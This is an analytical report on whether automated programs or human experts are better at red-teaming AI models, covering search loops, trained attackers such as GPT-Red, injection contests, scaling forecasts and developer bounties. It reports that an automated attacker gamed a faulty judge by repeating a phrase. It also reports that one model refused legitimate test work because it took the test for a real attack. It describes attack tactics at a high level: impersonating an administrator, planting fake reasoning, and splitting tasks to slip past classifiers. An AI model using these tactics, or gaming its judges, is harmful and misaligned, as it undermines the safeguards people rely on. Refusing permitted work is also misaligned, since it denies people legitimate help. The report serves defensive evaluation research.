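Most experts don't work from a fixed list. They try something, look at the answer and change the attack. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a loop with four steps:

1. **Propose:** write one or more candidate attacks.
2. **Score:** run them on the target and measure how close each came to succeeding.
3. **Select:** keep the most promising.
4. **Update:** use the results to change how the next candidates are written.

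In the search method used by Nasr and colleagues, a language model repeatedly suggests changes to the best attacks so far. Other programs calculate which small changes to the text would help most, which usually requires access to the target model's internals. One well-known example makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider methods that calculate changes this way unreliable for language models and generally recommend working with ordinary text.

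The number of tries the loop needs depends heavily on how much detail the score gives. Suppose an attack works only if three separate choices are right, and a random guess at each has a one-in-ten chance of being right. If the score shows only success or failure, the program needs about 1,000 tries on average. If it shows which choices are right, the program can settle them one at a time in about 30 tries. A target that answers every failed attempt with the same refusal gives the program almost no information about which attempts to build on.

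An attacker that gets useful feedback does better by revising its attacks than by starting again. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker that they had not trained for the task a fixed number of queries to a defending model. It succeeded more often when it refined its attacks in sequence than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage was clearest with many queries. The attacker could see the defender's full response, feedback from AI judges and the probabilities the defender had assigned to its words. An outsider attacking a commercial product would usually see much less.

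A language model can also decide how to combine known attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that chooses techniques, combines them and scores the results. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with an 85% success rate. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. The model directing the agent sometimes refused to help because it treated the test as a real attack.

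Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped develop the agent, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better in areas with little attack history. This may be a weakness of search in general, because the loop copies an expert's trial and error but starts from what the language model has already learned, including published attacks.

### Training an attacker

A search program can find a clever attack without getting better at finding the next one. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model, making behaviour that led to success more likely in future. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that such training improved an ordinary safety-trained model's attacks, including on harmful goals not used in training.

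OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale with GPT-Red. The company started from GPT-5.5 and trained the model with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In each round, the training system chose a task, a place to insert the attack and a harmful goal. GPT-Red tried draft attacks on a defending model and submitted one. It received a reward if the attack worked, while the defender received one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both models learned from the result, so each faced a stronger opponent as training continued.

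Developers could also train an attacker model on competition records. A model trained only on successful attacks would mostly learn what finished attacks look like. Failed attempts might be more useful, since they show what people changed after each one. The Arena's logs include failed attempts but not what the participants were thinking, so a model might learn to imitate their revisions without learning the reasons for them.

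Rewarding an attacking model only for success tends to make its attacks more alike. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a small attacking model in three separate runs. By the end of training, its attacks on each request were 61% to 63% as varied as the untrained model's, even though its success rate had risen.

A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), attributes the narrowing to the reward. Attacks similar to earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those similar to earlier failures, so training favoured attacks like the ones that had already worked. Variety fell sooner against a fixed defender. At the twelfth iteration, it was at 50% of its original level, compared with 89% when the defender was also learning.

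OpenAI had the same problem in early experiments, when GPT-Red's predecessors trained against a single defender and often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different defenders helped. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that broke one model did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

Another remedy is to reward variety directly. Zorz describes a system called PIPETTE that sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking program an extra reward for using a technique it has not used before. Sorting by technique measures variety better than comparing wording does, but a technique that is new to the program may already be familiar to human experts.

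### Copying attacks and copying invention

A program may reproduce hundreds of an expert's attacks and still not be able to replace the expert. The attacks work only while the weaknesses they exploit remain. When the attacks stop working, an expert can form a new idea about why the model refuses, or look for a weakness elsewhere in the system. Testing a new safeguard depends most on this ability, because the developer has usually dealt with the known attacks already.

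When an automated attacker succeeds on a new task, that is weak evidence that it has invented a new attack, because an old one may work there too. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, after letting it practise on a simulation. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It did so by posing as a trusted administrator, but people had been impersonating authority in attacks on AI models long before that.

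A better test would start with a target that resists the stored attacks, their recombinations and an ordinary search. The program would have to break it with a technique that expert judges could not match to anything published before the program's training data ended. The judges should not know whether a person or a program wrote the attack. The developer would then fix the underlying weakness, not just block the wording, and let the program try again. One new technique might be luck, but several in a row, each after a fix, would be hard to explain without some ability to invent. For comparison, human experts could attack the same targets with the same number of queries.

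GPT-Red's training resembles part of this test. In controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recover as the attacker moved on to another. The attacks also became more complex over time. The attacker evidently did more than replay a fixed list. However, it adapted over a long training run with constant feedback, whereas a human expert may need to find a new approach within a few hours. The later strategies may also have been part of the underlying model's existing knowledge and not needed earlier.

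The best candidate for a real invention by GPT-Red used a basic technique that human attackers had already used. GPT-Red planted text that looked like the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's conclusion as its own. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red discovered this attack independently, that it was novel at the time, and that other researchers found it at about the same time. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed "faux reasoning" among the common strategies of human participants in the spring 2025 contest. Those attacks also imitated a model's internal reasoning, so that the model would treat a request as one it had already approved. GPT-Red's version may have been more elaborate, and it may have reached the idea without copying anyone.

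A second experiment measured what training added to search by giving GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. Wallace and colleagues do not report whether those later attacks used new techniques or improved familiar ones.

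GPT-Red also had to invent less than a person would. The researchers gave it the scenario, the goal and usually the exact place to insert the attack, and they gave it no reward for attacks that broke the rules. The rules prevented cheating but also excluded some of the more surprising things that people do. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, one of the most serious finds depended on a programming error outside the classifier that participants were meant to defeat. GPT-Red broke more of the Arena's scenarios than human participants had, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it missed.

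## How automated attackers compare with human experts

Published tests have produced sharply conflicting results on whether programs attack AI models better than people do. In a comparison from October 2025, human participants broke every scenario and an automated search broke 69%. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a success rate of 84% for its trained attacker, GPT-Red, and 13% for humans. Automated attackers improved between the two tests, but the tests also measured human success differently. The first counted the best result from a large crowd, and the second seems to have counted something closer to an average.

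### A crowd against one program

For their 2025 comparison, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and a top prize of $8,000. The participants and the researchers' search program had 29 scenarios in common, which combined several models with several defences against prompt injection. With up to 800 queries per scenario, the program broke 20 of the 29 (69%).

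The human figure of 100% means that at least one person broke each scenario. Fewer than 500 people usually tried each one, but a crowd of several hundred can get close to 100% even if almost every member would fail alone.

An appendix to the paper compares the program with individual participants. Only three of them tried all 29 scenarios. The best of the three broke about 75%, narrowly beating the program by roughly two scenarios, and the program beat the other two participants. These three are a poor guide to how the program would have ranked among the competition's strongest attackers, some of whom may have concentrated on a few scenarios.

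The test conditions put both the human participants and the program at a disadvantage. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, and the scoring rewarded short attacks. To score, an attack also had to leave the agent able to finish the user's task, but the comparison with the program ignored that requirement. The program wasn't rewarded for short attacks, and when it attacked filters it had access to their confidence levels.

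But the program got only one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Four runs would break 99% of the scenarios if every run had an independent 69% chance in each, but extra runs would achieve nothing if the program was incapable of breaking the nine it failed to break the first time. Nasr and colleagues expect extra runs would have helped significantly. Longer runs probably wouldn't have, because the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. The program wrote its attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

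### People who chose to automate

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) came to the opposite conclusion using data from Crucible, a free set of hacking puzzles run by the security company Dreadnode. In a typical puzzle, the player has to get a protected language model to reveal a secret. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

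Of about 6,600 user–puzzle pairs, 347 involved automation. That share matches the paper's 5.2% figure, although the paper describes it as the share of users who automated.

Differences in which puzzles people automated and which they attempted by hand explain little of the gap in success rates. Based on the published results for each puzzle, manual players would have solved about 48% of the mix that people automated, almost exactly their actual rate. The gap depends somewhat on two puzzles that nobody solved by hand. Without them, the estimate for manual players rises to about 54% and the rate for automated work to about 71%, which leaves a gap of 17 percentage points.

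Persistence is a more serious problem, because it partly determined which sessions counted as automated. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious cases. A session in which someone tried a puzzle five times and gave up therefore counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions.

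That difference in volume could explain the whole gap. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 15% chance of at least one success, and 472 would almost certainly produce one. Real attempts aren't independent, and success rates ranged from 28% on the easiest puzzle to 0.03% on the hardest, but the calculation shows that the 69.5% is weak evidence of the quality of automated attacks. The most active user sent 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the total.

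The people who automated their attacks probably also differed in skill from those who worked manually. Writing a script takes some programming experience, while the manual group included many casual visitors. About 41% of users never solved anything.

Self-selection may also explain a difference within the automated group. Purely automated attempts solved 76.9% of puzzles, but attempts that mixed automated and manual sessions solved only 63.1%. People probably switched methods when the first one failed, so the mixed cases were the harder ones. This is more likely than human involvement making the attacks worse.

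Manual solutions were usually quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. This comparison is no fairer than the other one, because it leaves out everyone who failed, and a player who solves an easy puzzle in three messages has no reason to write a script. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that players tend to automate harder puzzles.

The automated attacks also depended on people, who decided what each script should try. In one session, the successful request came after 613 failures, long after most people would have given up on the idea. Crucible is therefore decent evidence that testers should have tools for trying many variations, but poor evidence that a program can replace them. A better experiment would use the same testers throughout and randomly choose which puzzles they could automate.

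### GPT-Red and the 13%

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with humans on the scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, so it had not memorised how to break them.

The human figure is hard to interpret because the announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the technical paper by Wallace and colleagues compares "average ASR", the average attack success rate, using a dataset of attacks that people had written for the Arena. A group's average success rate and its combined total can differ greatly. Only 8.5% of the Arena's attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, yet participants as a group broke that model in every scenario. If the 13% is an average, Nasr and colleagues' method of counting would have given the humans a higher score.

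Another result in the paper suggests that the human result is an average. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans by writing a single attack, with no chance to test it on the target. An untested draft could easily match a typical human attack, particularly if the dataset included attacks written for other models, but it should not match the best work of people who could revise their attacks for days. Unlike GPT-5.5, GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting one.

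The Arena's participants also had less opportunity to break GPT-5.1 than other models. Dziemian and colleagues added it only for the second wave, and it received fewer attempts than the rest. Participants had 12 other models to attack and no particular reason to concentrate on GPT-5.1.

Even with these reservations, 84% is a strong result against a model that most attacks failed to break. An organiser who wants to know whether an agent resists injections in a given document would probably learn more from GPT-Red than from another hundred ordinary participants. No one yet knows whether GPT-Red would beat the Arena's five best people, given the same target and a week to work on it. Wallace and colleagues also trained it less on jailbreaks, image attacks and attacks spread over several messages, and the comparison tested none of these.

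### How success changes with the capability gap

Results from a single contest soon go out of date because both attackers and targets keep improving. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to find a rule that would still hold as models changed. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would not refuse to act as attackers, then tested them against 29 targets, for more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

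The attackers used four published methods that imitate human tactics such as role-play and persuasion. Each method allowed up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept only the best method's result for each pair of attacker and target. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. Success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. To describe the fall, the researchers converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For the typical target, the attack success rate s then follows

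ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

When attacker and target have the same score, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the target's odds of answering an exam question correctly double while the attacker's stay the same, the attacker's odds of success fall by a factor of 2^1.73, or about 3.3.

Panfilov and colleagues used this line to forecast the success of a human attacker, who they assumed would score 89.8% on the exam. The table applies the same formula to the study's best attacker, which scored about 62%, to the assumed human, and to an attacker that is always as capable as its target.

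| Target's exam score | Best attacker in the study | Assumed human | Attacker equal to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 64% | 31% |
| 89.8% | 2.4% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 0.7% | 31% |

If the rule holds, human testers who don't improve will gradually stop finding anything, even in unsafe models, so a clean report from the same team will mean less each year. Automated testing would hold up better, but only if the attacker were replaced as often as the target. An outside evaluator restricted to last year's models would fall behind much as the human team would.

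When someone releases a much stronger open model, attackers can use it against older systems that are still in service, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting those systems.

### Where the forecast is weak

The human score of 89.8% is an assumption, and it is doubtful that an exam can measure what makes a person good at red-teaming. The top performer in Gray Swan's first contest was a lawyer. In the study, attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters, although no multiple-choice test measures it directly.

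No attacker in the study scored much above 62%, so the forecast for a person who scores 89.8% depends on a relationship observed among much weaker attackers. The forecast is also very sensitive near the top of the scale, where the predicted human success rate drops from 11% to 0.7% as a model's exam score rises from 95% to 99%. A few wrong answer keys in the exam could shift a model's score by much of that four-point gap.

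A target model's robustness depends only partly on its capability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, and the forecast excludes them. Later Llama models followed the general trend again, so a developer can evidently make a model more or less robust than its capability predicts.

Results from real human attackers fit the rule poorly. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on a difficult science test and found a correlation of −0.31, which was not statistically significant and accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but people broke Gemini on 8.5% of attempts and Kimi on 4.8%. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link between capability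 and robustness, but the results suggest that the developer's training methods matter more.

An attacker's skill at red-teaming can also differ from what its general capability would predict. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and attack training made it much better at red-teaming than the original model. An exam in academic subjects would be unlikely to detect that difference.

The forecast's least realistic assumption is that human attackers' abilities stay fixed. Panfilov and colleagues concede that people are lifelong learners who reuse tricks from one harmful request on another. Attackers can also use the newest models as assistants, in which case the capability gap that matters is between the target and the attacker's tools. The forecast applies best to someone working alone with a chat window, and expert red-teamers have less and less reason to work that way.

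### Tests from late 2026

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) repeated the idea of testing attackers against defenders, using much stronger models. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent reads a planted instruction to do something unrelated to its task, such as logging a patient's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The instructions were harmless so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger.

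The attacker was a swarm of 16 copies of a model, organised in eight pairs that each started with a different strategy. The copies had access to the best attacks so far and could leave notes for one another. Together they could query the target up to 320 times. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that each attacker broke within the first 150 queries.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
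|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Gemini 4 Argon's results are the best support so far for the capability-gap idea. An evaluator using only the three Flash models would have broken none of the 100 scenarios, while Argon broke 13, and 34 when it could use all 320 queries. In a separate analysis, two open-weight attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each broke about 3%.

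The other results in the table fit the rule less well. When a model attacks a copy of itself, the capability gap is zero, so the rule predicts similar success rates, but the actual rates were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. Kimi K3 is a capable model, yet even the weakest attacker broke it in 91% of scenarios. Both results again suggest that robustness depends heavily on how developers train a model to handle instructions it finds in documents.

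Kurakin and colleagues also found that a program can reuse a successful strategy in later scenarios, which resembles the lifelong learning that Panfilov and colleagues attribute to people. Argon broke 65% of scenarios in 150 queries when it attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no stored strategies, and 95% when it could save and reuse the strategies that worked.

No people took part in this test. Kurakin and colleagues still say that human red-teaming may be nearing saturation, because recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks collected in the Arena. However, people had no chance to revise those stored attacks against the new models, whereas Kurakin and colleagues' program was allowed to revise its own.

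*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that turns untrusted text into images, combined results from human experts and automated attackers. Seven experts from a specialist company spent 144 hours on attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 of these broke at least one model, with or without the defence. That comes to about $52 and 22 minutes per successful strategy, though many may be variations on one idea. Combining the results is a sensible way to measure coverage, because a developer needs to know about a weakness no matter who found it, but it doesn't show whether the developer could have done without the experts or the automated attackers.

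Developers' own reports have a similar gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, covers both Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, and the human Arena, but as separate tests. OpenAI updated its report on GPT-5.6 in August, and according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks through chat, while 3.77% of attacks succeeded when they came through material the agent read. These rates are for an attacker whose attacks OpenAI had used to train GPT-5.6. A human expert who attacks differently might do considerably better or worse.

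None of these tests gave recognised top attackers and a current program the same targets, information and budget. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode had not done so for its red-teaming agent either. He expects skilled people to keep an advantage in long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and combining several flaws in a new way. His opinion is informed by building such tools, but it dates from May 2026, before GPT-Red and the Gemini 4 models.

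### Flaws that a program can check

The clearest evidence that AI can do an expert's work of finding weaknesses comes from outside red-teaming. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic on 28 July 2026, describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

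Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

The reviewers had not found this attack on HAWK, so the model can't have replayed a known one. The result is therefore better evidence of invention than most successes in AI red-teaming, where an old trick may still work. But a researcher took part, so it doesn't show what the model would have found alone, and one success can't show how often the approach fails.

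AI models have also become good at finding flaws in ordinary software. Lee and Brumley's test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in finding flaws in source code and building working demonstrations of them. Kurakin and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon reached 87% of the capabilities on the test, while four other models reached between 22% and 54%. Argon was also the best at prompt injection, and the two weakest models on ExploitBench were also the two weakest attackers against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same skills may help with both tasks, but five models are a small sample, and a generally stronger model would tend to do better at everything.

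This success may not carry over to jailbreaks, mainly because their results are harder to check. A program written to exploit a software flaw either works or doesn't, and anyone with the public key can check whether a forged signature passes. In such settings, an automated attacker can try millions of ideas and discard the failures without asking a person. After a jailbreak, somebody has to judge whether the answer is accurate and detailed enough to help with something dangerous. In biology or chemistry, few people are qualified to do that, and they can't safely try out the instructions.

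When successes are rare, even a small rate of judging errors can make most reported successes false. Suppose a program tests 10,000 candidate jailbreaks, of which ten work, and an automated judge recognises all ten but also wrongly passes 1% of the failures. The judge will report about 110 successes, of which about 100 will be false. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) used automated tests to look for failures in models' behaviour, and people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures the software flagged.

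A program that learns from a faulty judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make a model print a chosen phrase, and the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times. This exploited a known tendency of language models and revealed little about the defence. People exploit judges too, as the most successful participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty mainly did, but a program has many more chances to find a mistake because it can test far more answers.

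One result suggests that a poor judge may do less harm than this. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the model that scored its attempts. With 25 tries per request, the share of requests on which at least one attack worked hardly changed. A better judge only made the top-ranked attack more likely to be a good one. But both attackers in that experiment were small, and a more reliable judge still had to identify the real successes afterwards. In a search over millions of candidates, someone would have to check everything the weak judge let through.

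Prompt injection is closer to software in this respect, because a program can usually check whether an agent took the forbidden action. Kurakin and colleagues gave an attack 0.4 points if the agent used the right tool, and up to 0.6 more depending on how many details it got right. An attack counted as a success only if it scored above 0.99. The score therefore gave the attacker feedback on partial progress, and no human had to interpret the result. GPT-Red's training on injections also relied partly on exact checks.

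That may be why the most impressive automated results so far are for injections. These results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, where a refusal gives the attacker little information for improving the next attempt and a detailed answer may be wrong. Attacking a commercial model also differs from attacking HAWK, a published design that anyone could attack privately for as long as they liked. The company selling access to the model can ban an account after a few suspicious requests and change its filters the next day.

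## How evaluations recruit top attackers and report on them

AI developers still recruit people to attack their models, even when they have strong automated attackers. They run bounties for approved testers, sponsor open competitions, hire specialist firms and give government teams access before release. Anthropic did all four for Claude Fable 5 and reported the results in its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The table compares those tests with a biological misuse bounty that OpenAI ran at about the same time.

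| Arrangement | What testers attacked | Time | Pay | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, raised to $50,000 in July | Invited specialists and approved applicants |
| Anthropic's private bounty | Fable 5 | A brief period before launch | Rewards for breaks, then an hourly rate | People who passed verification |
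| Anthropic's public bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Still running at launch | Rewards for breaks | Members of the public |
| Outside firms | Mostly the modified Opus 4.8 | From about 20 hours to about ten days | Not disclosed | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE |
| UK AI Security Institute | The final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Staff salaries | The institute's red-teamers and cybersecurity experts |

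### Pay, access and secrecy

In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. According to Cyber Security News, OpenAI invited a vetted group of biology red-teamers and also considered new applicants with experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and added GPT-5.6. Past applicants did not have to reapply, so part of the pool may carry over from one model to the next.

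The task had become easier since 2025, when OpenAI required a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions. If a jailbreak works on each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of clearing ten questions and a 33% chance of clearing five. A winner in 2026 after none in 2025 would therefore not show that the safeguards had weakened.

When safeguards are good, a prize paid only for success offers low expected pay. Suppose an expert thinks 100 hours of work would give her a 1% chance of winning $50,000. Her expected pay is $5 an hour, or less if a rival might win the prize first. Bigger prizes can draw skilled people to hard targets, as they seem to have done at Google, but an expert with other offers may prefer a fee that doesn't depend on success.

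After its private testers had made 2,000 submissions without success, Anthropic continued the bounty as hourly-paid work because the task was so hard and it wanted to keep participants engaged. Hourly pay also leaves a record of time spent, which most bounties lack.

Anthropic's bounty testers had weaker tools than many real attackers would have. They worked in a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on Gray Swan's contest platform. They could write the system prompt and use other models for help. But they had no direct programmatic access to the target, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

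Anthropic's own attacking program could rewind. It used a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training and had up to 400 turns to complete each short hacking task, which it could split into harmless-looking pieces. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 73% on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards. Anthropic notes that real attackers could split tasks in the same way, so a fairer test of human skill would have let people rewind too.

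Secrecy rules keep some good attackers away. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding, which is a serious drawback for academics who need to publish. Under its general bug bounty rules, Anthropic requires written confirmation before a researcher discloses a flaw, but it promises never to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It also bars anyone who is on a sanctions list or lives in a country under US sanctions, which excludes some countries where state-backed hackers work.

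That general bounty pays for flaws in software and infrastructure and excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report by email. OpenAI (2026) also excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty but runs occasional private campaigns for them. The public programme accepts prompt injections only if they work at least half the time. An injection that works one time in five would not qualify, even though it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once against an agent that reads ten copies of it.

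Companies have opened some channels for reporting jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic offered early access to an unreleased safeguard and up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, the company started a HackerOne programme for reporting ways around its cyber safeguards (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

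Google DeepMind has reached outside attackers partly through shared contests. Gray Swan lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the co-sponsors of its 2025 challenge, which was open to the public and awarded $171,800 in prizes. The sponsoring labs received the full set of attacks. Google DeepMind also helped pay for Gray Swan's October 2026 competition.

Government teams have more freedom to choose what they test. Anthropic let the AI Security Institute choose what to examine in Fable 5's safeguards, though only for a short time. In the US, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the June fix. Anthropic describes those tests in one sentence and doesn't give the number of testers, their hours or their methods. The company has since promised government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and technical staff to help them.

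### Whether developers depend on the same people

At least some attackers work on several companies' models. Davies says his team at the AI Security Institute has worked with most leading laboratories, including with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Gray Swan's community attacked models from several developers in 2025, and Anthropic used the same platform for its Fable 5 bounty. People can also move from the community to the institute, as the ten best attackers in the 2025 challenge won fast-tracked job interviews at both Gray Swan and the institute.

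Neither OpenAI's bounty rules nor Anthropic's system card names the participants, so outsiders can't count how many people tested both companies' models or how many of the 2025 winners now work for the British government.

Sharing attackers makes comparisons between models fairer, because differences in results are less likely to come from the testers. It also gives the evaluations the same blind spots. If the people in a company's bounty also work for its contractors, clean results from both are weaker evidence than the independent results that Kaur's calculation assumes.

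Comparisons over time are more easily distorted by changes in the team. A team's fastest member might break a safeguard in five hours, while the next best member needs 20. If the fastest member leaves before the team tests an equally strong model, the recorded time will quadruple, and the new model will look much safer. This could affect the institute's results, since it compares models partly by how long experts take to break them. There seem to be no public figures on turnover in its team or on how departures have changed its results.

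A team could check for this by timing how long new members take to break a safeguard that former members had already broken, without telling them how it was done. If the new members take about as long as the former members did, measurements from before and after the change in membership are probably comparable. The developer would have to keep the old version of the safeguard running, and the check wouldn't work if someone had published the successful attack in the meantime.

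### What developers disclose about human testing

In 2025, Anthropic reported how many attackers took part in its Constitutional Classifiers bounty, their estimated hours and their range of experience. The Fable 5 system card gives much less detail about its attackers.

| Test | Attackers | Effort | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifier bounty | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak |
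| Fable 5 private bounty | Not given | 2,000 submissions | No breaks |
| Public bounty on the modified Opus 4.8 | Not given | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Not given | About ten days on two methods | One hard task and several simpler ones broken |
| 10a Labs | Not given | About 20 hours | No breaks |
| ALICE | Not given | Not given | No tasks completed |

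Anthropic does not say what share of attempts or breaks came from the most active people in the Fable 5 bounties, or how experienced they were. The 1,000 hours could have come from 1,000 people who tried for an hour each, or from five who spent 200 hours each. Participants averaged 100 attempts an hour, or one every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick variations.

At launch, Anthropic said its bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Judging by the system card, most of that time went into attacking a modified Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The modified Opus used the same main classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Anthropic believes the two systems are similar but acknowledges they are not identical.

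The most useful result on whether a few experts matter is from Trajectory Labs. Its small specialist team got the modified Opus to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, using the firm's own software and many repeated attempts. The crowd in the public bounty had not managed this in 100,000 attempts, and its two successes were on simpler tasks. But the firm had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and then spent five days adapting it, and it may have had better access than the crowd, so the comparison can't separate skill from those advantages.

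Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Testing that standard requires top experts, so the testers' names and records are part of the evidence. A company could protect testers' privacy by giving each one a number instead of a name and reporting their years of experience, hours worked and earlier results.

Attackers outside the original group reported further bypasses after the launch, though it is unclear how many were new. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told officials that the method Amazon's researchers had found was relatively simple. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government's reaction was "way out of line" with its contents.

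If the method was so simple, earlier testers may have missed it because they were looking for something else. Anthropic had given many of them long offensive tasks, such as building ransomware, which they could not complete just by getting the model to point out a vulnerability. The AI Security Institute had already obtained answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities before the launch, so this kind of failure had occurred before, though Amazon's technique may have been new.

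Other claims are harder to judge. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak soon after the release. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for AI flaws, claims in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it already held 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5. If that is true, a separate community had found a good number of jailbreaks, but 0DIN has a commercial interest in such claims, and the number of jailbreaks is weak evidence of how harmful they are.

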